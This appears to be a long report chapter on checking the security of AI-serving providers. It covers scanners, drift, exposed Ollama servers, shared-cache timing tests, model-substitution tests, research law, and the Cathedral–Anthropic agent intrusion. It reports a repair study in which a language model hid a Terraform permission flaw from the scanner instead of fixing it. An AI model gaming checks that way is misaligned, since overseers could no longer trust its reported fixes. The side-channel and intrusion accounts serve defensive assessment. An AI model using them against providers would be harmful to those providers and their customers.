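Researchers were scanning infrastructure code well before Kubernetes became the usual way to serve models. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) examined 50,323 scripts for two tools that set up servers. It found 46,600 "security smells" (patterns that suggest a weakness), including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. *GLITCH* (Saavedra, 2022) extended the approach to three tools and 196,755 scripts, and found all nine kinds of smell in every dataset. These studies established that smells were common, but an attacker could not necessarily exploit them.

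A larger study of Kubernetes appeared in September 2026. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, first analysed 2,613 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They sorted the problems into five categories:

| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Access and privileges | 23.8% |
| Resource management and health checks | 21.5% |
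| Encryption and permission management | 20.3% |
| Image and network security | 19.0% |
| File systems | 15.4% |

These shares show what programmers ask about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often.

The researchers then ran three scanners on 10,000 configuration files from GitHub and found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations. The scanners rated 60% of these low severity, 38% medium and 1.5% (about 220) high. The sample does not represent GitHub as a whole, because the researchers searched for files using keywords related to misconfiguration, and public files often include exercises and abandoned projects.

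Ghorab and colleagues followed 73 projects from an early version to a stable one and found that developers corrected 55% of the problems with resources and health checks but only 16% of those with access and privileges. This is the most useful result for an assessor because it means a "stable" label is better evidence of whether software keeps running than of what an intruder could do with it.

Whether a person or a language model wrote the code may also matter. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked language models to write infrastructure code for 100 tasks and compared it with 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' code drew 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner warnings per resource. Just over half of the tasks requested an insecure setting, but the gap remained when Shaw excluded them. Raw warning rates can mislead because they vary with file size. Human-written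 files that declared a single resource drew 4.5 warnings per resource, while those that declared twenty or more drew 1.1. A provider could therefore improve its average merely by combining small files.

### Why a warning is not a finding

A scanner warning means a file matches a rule. It becomes a finding once someone establishes that the setting is in force and that an attacker could benefit from it. Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if exploitable files are rare.

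The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 manifests are exploitable, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 950. It gives 45 true warnings and 190 false ones, so only 45 of its 235 warnings, or 19%, are real. In general, if p is the share of files that are exploitable, c the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless files that it flags, the share of warnings that are real is

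pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

If 500 of the 1,000 manifests were exploitable, 82% of the same scanner's warnings would be correct. To judge a warning, an assessor therefore has to consider both the scanner's accuracy and how common exploitable files are likely to be.

An assessor can learn more from a pass than from a warning. In the first example, the scanner passes 765 manifests, of which only five are exploitable, so a pass cuts the chance of an exploitable fault from 5% to about 0.7%. This holds only if the scanner catches 90% of exploitable faults, and Krieger and colleagues' results suggest that it would catch far fewer of those in roles and permissions.

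Most of a security scanner's warnings about configuration files can be wrong. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) tested scanners on real files that tell GitHub how to build and release software. One general scanner found 59% of the weaknesses, but only 23% of its warnings were correct. Another found just 11% of the weaknesses, and 57% of its warnings were correct.

Precision also depends on the kind of fault. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for faults in programs that connect AI models to outside tools. When a fault was visible in the text itself, such as a dependency with no fixed version, 79% to 93% of the scanner's warnings were correct, compared with 17% to 24% when the answer depended on how the program later used a value. By the same reasoning, a warning about `privileged: true` in Tarn's manifest would be more likely to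 be correct than one about a service account whose use the scanner has to infer.

Conversely, a warning can disappear while the fault remains. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested language models on repairing Terraform files that a scanner had flagged. The main model removed the targeted warning in 83% of cases, but only 10% of the repaired files passed a full scan. For 14 repairs to real-world files, the researchers could compare the planned infrastructure before and after. In ten of these, the scanner no longer flagged the flaw, but it was still there. In a typical case, the model rearranged a permission so that the scanner's rule no longer matched it, but the permission still covered every resource.

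In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, GPT-5.4 repaired 44% of the misconfigurations when given only the faulty file. It repaired 91% when the prompt also named and described the fault, and 98.6% when a second program also enforced Kubernetes' official format. Ghorab and colleagues counted a file as repaired if its format was valid and three scanners no longer flagged it, but they did not run the repaired files. The higher rates also depended on telling the model what was wrong, which an assessor examining an unfamiliar repository doesn't yet know.

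### Two providers with identical repositories

Suppose Tarn and a competitor, Fell, have identical repositories, and both deployed their services from them in March. In May, Fell's training jobs start failing at night. The engineer on duty suspects a missing permission and binds the training program's service account to `cluster-admin` by hand. The jobs resume, and nobody remembers to remove the binding.

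The two companies' files are the same, so every scanner and reader must now give them the same result. But an intruder who took over the training program could control Fell's whole cluster and not Tarn's. Publishing both repositories would not show the public this difference.

Whether Fell's own tools detect the change depends on how the engineer made it. If Fell declares its roles with Terraform and the engineer had added permissions to an existing role, Terraform would have reported the difference and included a step to undo it in its plan. A new binding is not in Terraform's records, so the comparison can show no difference. An auditor could still find the new binding by listing the bindings in the live cluster.

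The engineer's behaviour is not unusual. In interviews at a large cloud company, Yang and colleagues identified three common reasons for changing production by hand: fixing an incident, tuning performance and finding a bug. These changes can be legitimate, and some make a service safer. If Fell's engineer had blocked an attacker's address by editing a firewall that Terraform manages, the next routine update could have removed the block. An assessor who finds drift should ask what changed and why, and not automatically treat it as a security failure.

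### What links files to a running system

The Swiss centre uses automated reconciliation, in which a tool keeps correcting drift from the configuration files. Such reconciliation is good evidence that the objects the tool manages matched the files at the last check. An assessor should ask which objects the tool covers, whether it removes unknown ones, and who can pause it. At Fell, a tool that ignored unknown objects would have left the extra binding in place.

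A drift report lists differences without necessarily correcting them. In a long report, serious changes can be hard to spot among trivial ones. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes a program that ranks changes by their likely effect on security. In tests on more than 150 sets of Terraform files, filtering by rank removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. That would save engineers a lot of work, but an auditor should ask for the unfiltered report, since the 6% of security-relevant changes that were filtered out could include a serious one.

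The large cloud companies' audit logs can fill some of the gaps, because they record changes to cloud resources no matter which tool an engineer used. Yang and colleagues built an AI system that reads these logs and updates the Terraform files to match. It produced a correct update on the first attempt in 80% of 372 test cases. Such a system makes the files more accurate but doesn't necessarily make the service safer. If a similar tool covered Fell's cluster, it could copy the dangerous binding into the repository, where a reviewer might see it.

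AI agents can also inspect live systems directly. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) measured how well agents could find and diagnose faults in test cloud systems. A standard agent succeeded in 28% of tasks, while a pair of agents that had to confirm each observation with a second tool succeeded in 44%. Both setups used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, so newer models may do considerably better. They would still need a second tool, because an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that the logging has failed.

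Signed builds connect an image to its source code. The build system records which version of the source it used and the digest of the resulting image, then signs the record. An assessor can check that the manifest names the same digest. As the malicious LiteLLM release showed, the signature is only as trustworthy as the release process. A reproducible build provides stronger evidence, because someone outside Tarn can repeat it and compare the results bit by bit. Malka and colleagues note that Docker does not guarantee reproducibility by default, and that some other software distributions, including Debian, offer better guarantees.

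With all these records, an auditor could trace Tarn's converter from a version of its source code to a signed image, from the image to the manifest, and from the manifest to the digest that the live cluster reports. The auditor should choose the programs and the day of the check, so that Tarn cannot prepare one example in advance. Tarn's administrators would still control the cluster that produces the report, so ruling out a false report would require evidence they cannot alter, such as a statement signed by the hardware.

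## What can be measured from outside

Only an auditor with Tarn's cooperation can trace the converter from its source code to the live cluster. Everyone else has to rely on what is visible on the public internet or to a customer.

Outsiders can gather this evidence in three ways. In passive observation, a researcher reads records that others have made, without contacting the service. In active scanning, the researcher sends connections or requests to the service's public addresses without an account. In a customer test, the researcher buys an account and uses its normal functions, but chooses requests for what the responses reveal about the system. Passive records may be out of date. A scan shows the service as it is at the time, but it usually stops at the login and may need permission. A customer test gets past the login but shows only what the service sends back.

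### What each trace reveals

When Tarn gets an encryption certificate for a web address, the issuer normally records it in a Certificate Transparency log, which anyone can search. The logs can reveal addresses that Tarn never advertised, such as one for a monitoring page. They don't show whether the address still works or which program runs there. If Tarn gets one certificate that covers every name under its domain, the individual names don't appear in the log.

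Public image registries and code repositories reveal which components a company uses, and occasionally a key that someone published by mistake. As with any declared configuration, the company may be running something else.

A banner is the text a program returns when something connects to it, such as a page title or a version number. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, identified AI programs by their page titles, response headers and usual network ports. Search engines such as FOFA, Shodan and Censys continually connect to machines across the internet and store the banners, so the researchers didn't have to contact every address themselves. These indexes are incomplete. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), a post on a small security blog, describes exposing 13 imitation AI services to the internet.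 Within 72 hours, Censys had listed six of them and Shodan one. A banner can also be false, since a program can send any text its owner chooses.

Response headers are fields sent with each answer. Some report how long the server took, which is more useful to a tester than timing the response from outside because it excludes network delays. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) could read these times from more than half of the commercial services they tested, often in fields the providers had not documented.

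Customers can learn the most about a service when it gives them access to a machine, but only some services do. SemiAnalysis's testers rented machines from GPU clouds and could read software versions and list their neighbours on the network. Tarn could run the same checks on the GPU cloud it uses, but Tarn's own customers can't because they don't get access to a machine.

### Surveys of exposed AI services

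In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr reports a 2026 survey by Intruder, a company that sells security scanning. Intruder searched certificate logs for names that suggest AI, such as names beginning with "ai" or "llm", and for names of popular AI tools. It found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services.

Marr gives figures for four tools, but not the share of the million that lacked authentication. The largest problem was Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 1,652 of them, or 31%, answered without requiring a login. The shares were far lower for the other tools: 92 of more than 2,650 Flowise installations, 25 of more than 300 Langflow installations, and 24 of more than 12,000 Open WebUI installations. Across all four tools, about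 9% of installations lacked authentication, and 92% of those were Ollama servers.

Some of the open servers appeared to handle medical questions or manage cloud systems, judging by their replies to "Hello". Marr also identified 518 models that passed requests on to well-known commercial ones, presumably at the owner's expense. These exposures are real, but the article also claims that AI infrastructure is worse than any other software Intruder has investigated, without giving figures for the other software. The Hacker News ran a shorter version in May 2026, labelled as a partner contribution, so it does not independently confirm the results.

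The same month, Microsoft published findings from Defender for Cloud, a security product that runs inside customers' cloud accounts, so its figures include things no outside scan could detect. Microsoft reports that 15% of remote servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools, gave access to sensitive internal data or functions without a login. Some of these servers were connected to personnel systems and private code. MCP supports authorization but does not require it.

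Microsoft also attributes more than half of the successful attacks on cloud-native programs, including AI applications, to misconfiguration. This is a share of attacks, so it doesn't show how many services are misconfigured. It may be too high, because a monitoring product can recognise an open control page more easily than an attack through an unknown flaw. Microsoft doesn't say how many servers or attacks it counted, and the post recommends Defender as a remedy.

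In its post, Microsoft calls a misconfiguration exploitable when a service is publicly exposed and has weak or missing authentication, a distinction that is useful for reading any survey. By default, two agent programs, kagent and AutoGen Studio, had no login but were also not reachable from the internet. A researcher reading their documentation would learn about the missing login but not whether anyone had exposed an installation, and a scan would find an installation only after someone had exposed it.

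### Why the counts disagree

Several groups have counted Ollama servers on the internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scans. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, followed the servers for 293 days. The two studies' results differ greatly from each other and from those of the other groups.

| Source | Period | How it found servers | Ollama servers | Answered without a login |
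|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA's index | 155,423 | 80% of a sample |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Scans of every port | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | 14% of the 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108 | No figure |
| CyberDesserts | May 11, 2026 | Shodan's and Censys's indexes | 25,000–30,000 | No figure |
| Marr | 2026 | Names in certificate logs | More than 5,200 | 31% |

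The time window accounts for part of the difference. Of the 175,108 servers that SentinelLABS saw, 36% appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Counting every address seen in ten months will give a much larger number than counting those available on a given day, even if the number available at any one time stays the same.

Results also depend on how a survey finds and counts services. Hou and colleagues found that more than 210,000 of the 320,102 AI-related services in their survey had no valid domain name. A search of certificate logs by name, like Intruder's, would miss nearly all of these. In the same survey, one domain accounted for 6,206 services on two addresses, so a count of services can greatly exceed the number of organizations behind them.

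The percentages measure different things as well. Hou and colleagues counted a server as responsive if it answered requests to its programming interface. In their sample of 384 Ollama servers, 75% listed their models without a login, but only 57% responded to requests to generate text. Censys sent each server two questions and counted those that replied, so it would not have counted a server that was open but too slow. The rise from 18% in an earlier Cisco survey to 31% in Intruder's could come entirely from a change of method, because Cisco found its servers through Shodan and Intruder found them through certificate names. Marr concludes from the same two figures that the problem is growing.

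Decoys also inflate the counts. Security companies run programs that imitate vulnerable servers to watch attackers, and Zenity Labs describes decoys for Ollama, LiteLLM and other AI software. Censys became suspicious when more than 70% of the apparent Ollama hosts in one Amazon network ran 49 or more services, while none at the hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Removing hosts with more than 45 services cut the total from 21,100 to about 10,600. This rule is crude, because it would keep a decoy that imitates only Ollama and remove a real machine that runs many services, but it shows how much a count can depend on one filtering decision.

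*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on decoys, from an internet scan for servers that exchange medical images. Removing decoys, malformed responses and other false signals reduced the apparent exposure by 39%, but 3,979 servers that looked real still accepted connections without encryption or a login. Yaben and colleagues repeated the scan over five months and found no sign of maintenance on about half of the exposed servers. Repeated scans are one of the few ways an outsider can judge how promptly an operator installs patches, provided the service reveals its version.

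A server with current software can still be open to everyone. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 exposed servers in February 2026, of which roughly 1,000 ran versions with a particular known flaw. The other 11,000 would pass a check for that flaw, but an attacker could exploit any later flaw in Ollama on them without a password.

We can learn little about Tarn from these surveys, which mostly count tools that people install for themselves. Nearly half of the services in Hou and colleagues' survey were Ollama. According to SentinelLABS, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes a setting, so many of the exposed servers probably belong to people who changed it for convenience. Over half were on networks run by telecommunications companies, including home internet providers. Tarn uses vLLM, which made up only 2% of the services that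 Hou and colleagues found. Under 3% of the vLLM servers they sampled answered without a login. CyberDesserts suggests that vLLM is rarely visible because operators place it behind another program, as Tarn does by putting it behind a gateway. A survey could therefore miss Tarn entirely, or record a gateway that correctly refused a request, regardless of whether the cluster behind it was secure.

### Whether customers share a prompt cache

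To learn more about a service like Tarn, a researcher needs an account. With one, the researcher can find out, for example, whether customers share a prompt cache, which stores results so that an answer starts sooner when a prompt's opening repeats. Suppose a Tarn customer has just sent the base model a draft merger agreement. If customers share the cache, a competitor who guesses the opening pages could send them too, and a fast answer would suggest that someone else had sent the same text.

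Gu and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only two accounts. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The other then sends a prompt whose first 95% is identical, asks for a single token in reply and times the response. For comparison, the test also times new random prompts, which could not be in any cache. Because the letters are random, the test exposes nobody else's data, and another customer has almost certainly not sent the same sequence.

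The researchers took 250 measurements of each kind in random order. Let F₁(t) be the share of the repeated prompts that received a token within time t, and F₂(t) the same share for the new prompts. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₜ [F₁(t) − F₂(t)].

Without a shared cache, the two sets of times differ only by chance and D stays small. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They first used one account for both roles to check whether any caching occurs. They then used two accounts in the same organization, if the provider offered that option, and finally two unrelated accounts.

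Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for a model that converts text into numbers for searching, but its chat model shared the cache only within an organization. Anthropic also limited sharing to organizations, as its documentation said. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, so the counts are better evidence that such tests work than of how providers behave now.

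The tests were also cheap. The most demanding version sent each prompt 25 times from the first account, in case the provider had several servers with separate caches. That used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

A positive result is strong evidence that a cache is shared, because little else would make a prompt of random letters from one account speed up the response to the same prompt from another. A negative result is weaker evidence that no cache is shared, because the timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek documents its caching and reports in each answer how many tokens came from the cache. Gu and colleagues saw from this figure that their repeated prompts had reached the cache, yet the response times showed no detectable difference. DeepSeek's cache was separate for each user and so did no harm, but a similar provider that shared its cache and reported no token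 counts would also have passed the timing test. Heavy traffic can also hide the signal, which is the subject of *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker could learn from a shared cache. Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about a long prompt but could not reconstruct an unknown one. They could not reliably detect whether one additional token was cached, and each attempt cached the attacker's own guess, which spoiled later measurements. However, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks reconstructed victims' prompts with a 100% success rate. At least one of these attacks was run under easier conditions than a real attacker would have. According to Gu and colleagues, it ran on a local machine with no network delay, relied on knowing what kinds of prompts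 to expect, and took over 200 measurements per token. A customer whose prompts follow a known form, with a name and diagnosis filled in, is probably at more risk than one who writes freely.

The remedy is to make each stored result usable only by the customer whose prompt produced it. *Governing the KV Cache* does this by adding a customer-specific secret to the label under which the server stores the result. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the speed benefit, since unrelated customers seldom send prompts with the same long beginning. *Mirage* (2026) objects that this gives up all reuse between customers, which can be valuable where many of them use the same template. The provider could instead disguise the signal, but hiding it completely would mean delaying every cached answer until it took as long as one of the slowest uncached ones. Tarn could reasonably share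 results for templates it wrote itself and keep everything else separate.

### Whether the advertised model is answering

A customer can also test whether the provider serves the model it advertises. A provider might save money by answering some or all requests with a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An intruder who edited the record linking Tarn's model names to adapter files would produce a similar change. Three recent methods look for such changes using only the text of the answers, and each compares the suspected service with a trusted reference.

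*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents RUT, a method that compares a service with a copy of the model on the tester's own machine. RUT sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each and to the local copy 100 times each. It then scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to be. For each prompt, RUT calculates the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

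If both models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local answers, and the 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service uses a different model, the shares tend to bunch together. RUT applies a standard statistical test to decide whether the shares are too uneven to be due to chance.

RUT was good at detecting a completely different model or a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules. It often detected 4-bit versions of a model but mostly missed 8-bit ones, which behave almost like the original. On real services, it usually detected a difference for a Llama model hosted by Nebius and Novita, but not for a Gemma model hosted by Nebius. The method needs the model's weights, so it can test Tarn's public base model but not proprietary models. It can test the law firm's adapter only if Tarn lets the firm download it.

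*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts a service for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. IRIS first collects answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. It counts an answer as a "tell" if the genuine model would be very unlikely to give it.

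IRIS can also calculate in advance how many requests a test needs. Let ε be the share of requests that the provider sends to the substitute, and q the probability that one of the substitute's answers is a tell. Each request then produces a tell with probability of at least εq. The probability that m requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εqm). To keep the probability of missing the substitution below δ, the tester needs

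m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

rounded up. If Tarn sent 10% of requests to a substitute with a tell rate of 42%, and the tester accepted a 5% chance of missing it, then m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 71.3, or 72 requests. Detecting a substitute that received only 5% of requests would take 143.

This budget assumes that the tester accuses the provider after a single tell, so the genuine model must almost never produce one. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 5% over 72 requests, the genuine model must produce a tell in no more than about one answer in 1,440 (0.05/72). If it produced one in every hundred answers on average, the tester would accuse an honest provider about half the time. When models are hard to distinguish, the tester must instead check whether tells are more frequent than usual. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests that are substituted,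 so halving ε quadruples the number of requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on simulated substitutions among 17 models, with 80 requests per test and 30% of requests going to the substitute. They set aside 54 of the 272 pairs as too hard to distinguish. On the others, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. When they compared real providers that offered the same open-weight model, IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in the software that runs on the GPU. A positive result therefore shows only that two services behave differently, so a customer should ask for an explanation before alleging fraud.

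*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) deals with this problem by asking about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model often answers these questions the same way each time, even when it is wrong, while other models answer differently. KBF collects such questions and answers from the model developer's official service. It also measures how often that service disagrees with its own earlier answers, and takes a cautious upper estimate of this rate, p₀. The tester then asks the suspected service n of these questions and counts the mismatches, k. KBF raises an alarm if a service with mismatch rate p₀ would produce k or more mismatches less than 5% of the time.

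For example, if p₀ is 10% and the tester asks 200 questions, an honest service should average at most about 20 mismatches. It would produce 40 or more by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests. If the number of mismatches is below the threshold, KBF reports "SAME", which means only that the test found too few differences to rule out ordinary variation.

In controlled tests, KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. With so few honest cases, a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none. Fang and colleagues also tested 28 models offered by resellers on six platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the official versions. A test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once they had prepared the questions.

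All three methods become less reliable if the provider recognises the test and sends those requests to the genuine model. RUT's ordinary prompts and KBF's replaceable questions are harder to recognise than repeated requests for random strings. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested RUT against a provider that knows the method, and Fang and colleagues say KBF does not protect against one that recognises its questions perfectly.

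The law firm has no independent reference for its private adapter. It could ask the adapter a set of questions on the day of delivery, record the answers, and repeat the questions each month. Changed answers would give the firm reason to question Tarn, although a harmless software update might also alter some of them. The comparison would not reveal an adapter that someone had replaced before the first recording.

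### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 30% of services like Tarn have a serious security flaw, and that an outside test finds 40% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among 100 services, the test finds 12 of the 30 with a flaw and passes the other 18, along with the 70 sound services. A service that passes has an 18 in 88 chance of a serious flaw, or about 20%. If the test found 80% of the flaws, only six flawed services would pass, and the chance would fall to 6 in 76, or about 8%.

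In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the test and s is the share of flaws that the test finds, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

These figures are illustrative, and s is easy to overestimate because it covers all serious flaws, including kinds the test does not look for. A cache test might detect 95% of shared caches. If shared caches made up 5% of the serious flaws in services like Tarn, the test would find less than 5% of the total, and a clean result would reduce the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 29%. The test would still be well worth a few dollars to a customer worried about shared caches in particular.

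Combining tests helps if they check different things. Two tests that each found 40% of flaws, independently of each other, would together find 64%, and passing both would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 13%. Tests from outside are rarely that independent, because they reach the service through the same gateway. Repeating the cache test or adding a model test doesn't make the researcher any more likely to find a service account with too many permissions.

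Tests run by customers can sometimes find the flaw that lets an intruder in, as they could have at Hugging Face, but not the permissions and shared credentials that let the intruder spread. A clean result is therefore better evidence about how likely a first break-in is than about how much damage would follow.

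## Permission to test

To find out how far an intruder could spread through Tarn, a researcher has to do some of what an intruder does, which is usually a crime without permission. Authorization means that someone entitled to control a particular kind of access has consented to it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines it in almost the same way.

Being able to get into a system doesn't mean you are authorized to. If Tarn leaves a monitoring page open without a password, anyone can read it, but Tarn hasn't agreed to that. The law on such pages is unsettled. In a 2022 ruling on a dispute over LinkedIn profiles, a US appeals court concluded that the federal ban on unauthorized access probably doesn't cover web pages open to everyone. It is less clear whether the ban covers a page that Tarn exposed by mistake, but logging in with a password found on that page would almost certainly be unauthorized.

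Good intentions do not authorize a test either. A researcher who breaks into Tarn's converter to warn Tarn has still entered without consent, though a prosecutor may decide not to bring charges. A promise not to sue binds only whoever makes it. If Tarn makes one, the law firm, the GPU cloud and the public prosecutor can still take legal action.

### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and it lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence to entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, so using permitted access for a forbidden purpose doesn't count. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects this ruling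 to a change in prosecution policy the following year.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* told prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. Under the definition that Legal News reprinted, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) warns that the policy doesn't give researchers a defence in court or protect them from civil suits. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws.

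*DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) explains that the policy is part of the Justice Manual, the federal prosecutors' handbook. The department can therefore change it without Congress. The department has since moved its 2022 announcement to an archive of possibly outdated material. Archiving the announcement doesn't repeal the policy, but researchers should rely on the current manual instead.

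Terms of service are a contract between a provider and its customers. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) reports that federal prosecutors will also decline most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed. If Tarn's terms forbid security testing, a customer who times responses from two accounts could lose both accounts or face a civil claim, but federal charges would be unlikely.

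British law has offered researchers less, because the 1990 Act has no defence for good-faith research. The government has been moving slowly towards one. Campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly welcomed a pledge in December 2025 as the most significant movement in decades. When asked about the defence two months later, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, referred to an ongoing review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2026 the government put the reform into its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, provided that the bill delivers a workable defence.

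Steelwise's *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*, a post on a minor blog, reports a consensus among practitioners that the proposed defence is so narrow it would protect almost no one. The Record also describes the planned protections as limited, and reports that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. When one researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network, the officer replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest. Until a defence becomes law, British researchers have to rely on such reassurances.

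TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* records a February 2026 committee debate in which a supporter of reform cited the US as having a more favourable regime. That is fair, but the American advantage is mostly a written policy about whom to prosecute, and a statutory defence would give British researchers firmer protection.

The EU has no single rule that protects security researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to computer systems "without right", at least when someone breaks a security measure and the case is not minor. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires each state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability reports. It encourages, but does not require, guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Belgium has protected researchers by law since 2023 if they meet conditions such as reporting promptly and doing no more than necessary,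 and Portugal adopted similar protection in December 2025. A test of a service with machines in several member states may therefore be lawful in one and a crime in another.

### What a bug bounty permits

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Its scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw it covers, and its safe harbour protects researchers who follow the rules. A bounty can therefore permit tests that the provider's ordinary terms of service forbid.

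Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published fairly typical rules in May 2026. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They may not attack other people's accounts, keep any data or overload the systems, and they must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw. In return, Anthropic will not take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to comply.

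This is a promise not to sue. A court might well treat an invitation to test as consent, but the rules don't explicitly authorize the research. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, offers a standard clause that does. Its records list Anthropic's older disclosure program, which has since merged into the bounty, as covered by that clause. The field is blank in the entry for the May rules. That doesn't prove the protection has lapsed, but a careful researcher would ask before starting.

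### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral disagreed publicly over a test of this kind. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems through flaws in third-party software. The Washington Post was first to report the story, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report.

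According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral says its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's systems. It says they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages that discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice, and presents the result as a warning that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organizations.

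Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that these held business contacts and some basic user account records, but that Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into its software directly. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

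These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Cathedral is not reported to have claimed to have obtained any weights or source code, and its 12 successful hours could have followed several days of failed attempts. The companies disagree mainly about how serious the access was and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing. The May rules require researchers to report any data they access inadvertently. Whether Cathedral broke them depends on what it told Anthropic, which neither company has published. Cathedral reportedly answered that it minimized its access, but that concerns a different rule. That rule would matter if the agents opened private messages on purpose. They may only have listed the files they could read, which can be enough to prove access, and the news reports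 don't establish which happened.

It is also unclear whether the software was in scope. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties own or operate, even those under an Anthropic web address. The May bounty rules have no such exclusion and offer $100 for some flaws that third parties fix, so Anthropic evidently expected a few reports of this kind. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorized disclosure program. Anthropic's consent could have covered the test if Anthropic ran the software on its own machines, but Cathedral would also have needed the vendors' consent if they hosted it. Neither company has named the vendors, so outsiders cannot determine which was the case.

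### Whose consent a shared service needs

Tarn has the same difficulty with its GPU cloud. It can invite a researcher to attack its own software, but it doesn't own the machines underneath or the data of the other companies that use them.

| Test | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Time the answers to the tester's own prompts | Tarn, if its terms restrict testing |
| Take over the converter with a crafted upload | Tarn, and the GPU cloud if its terms restrict such tests |
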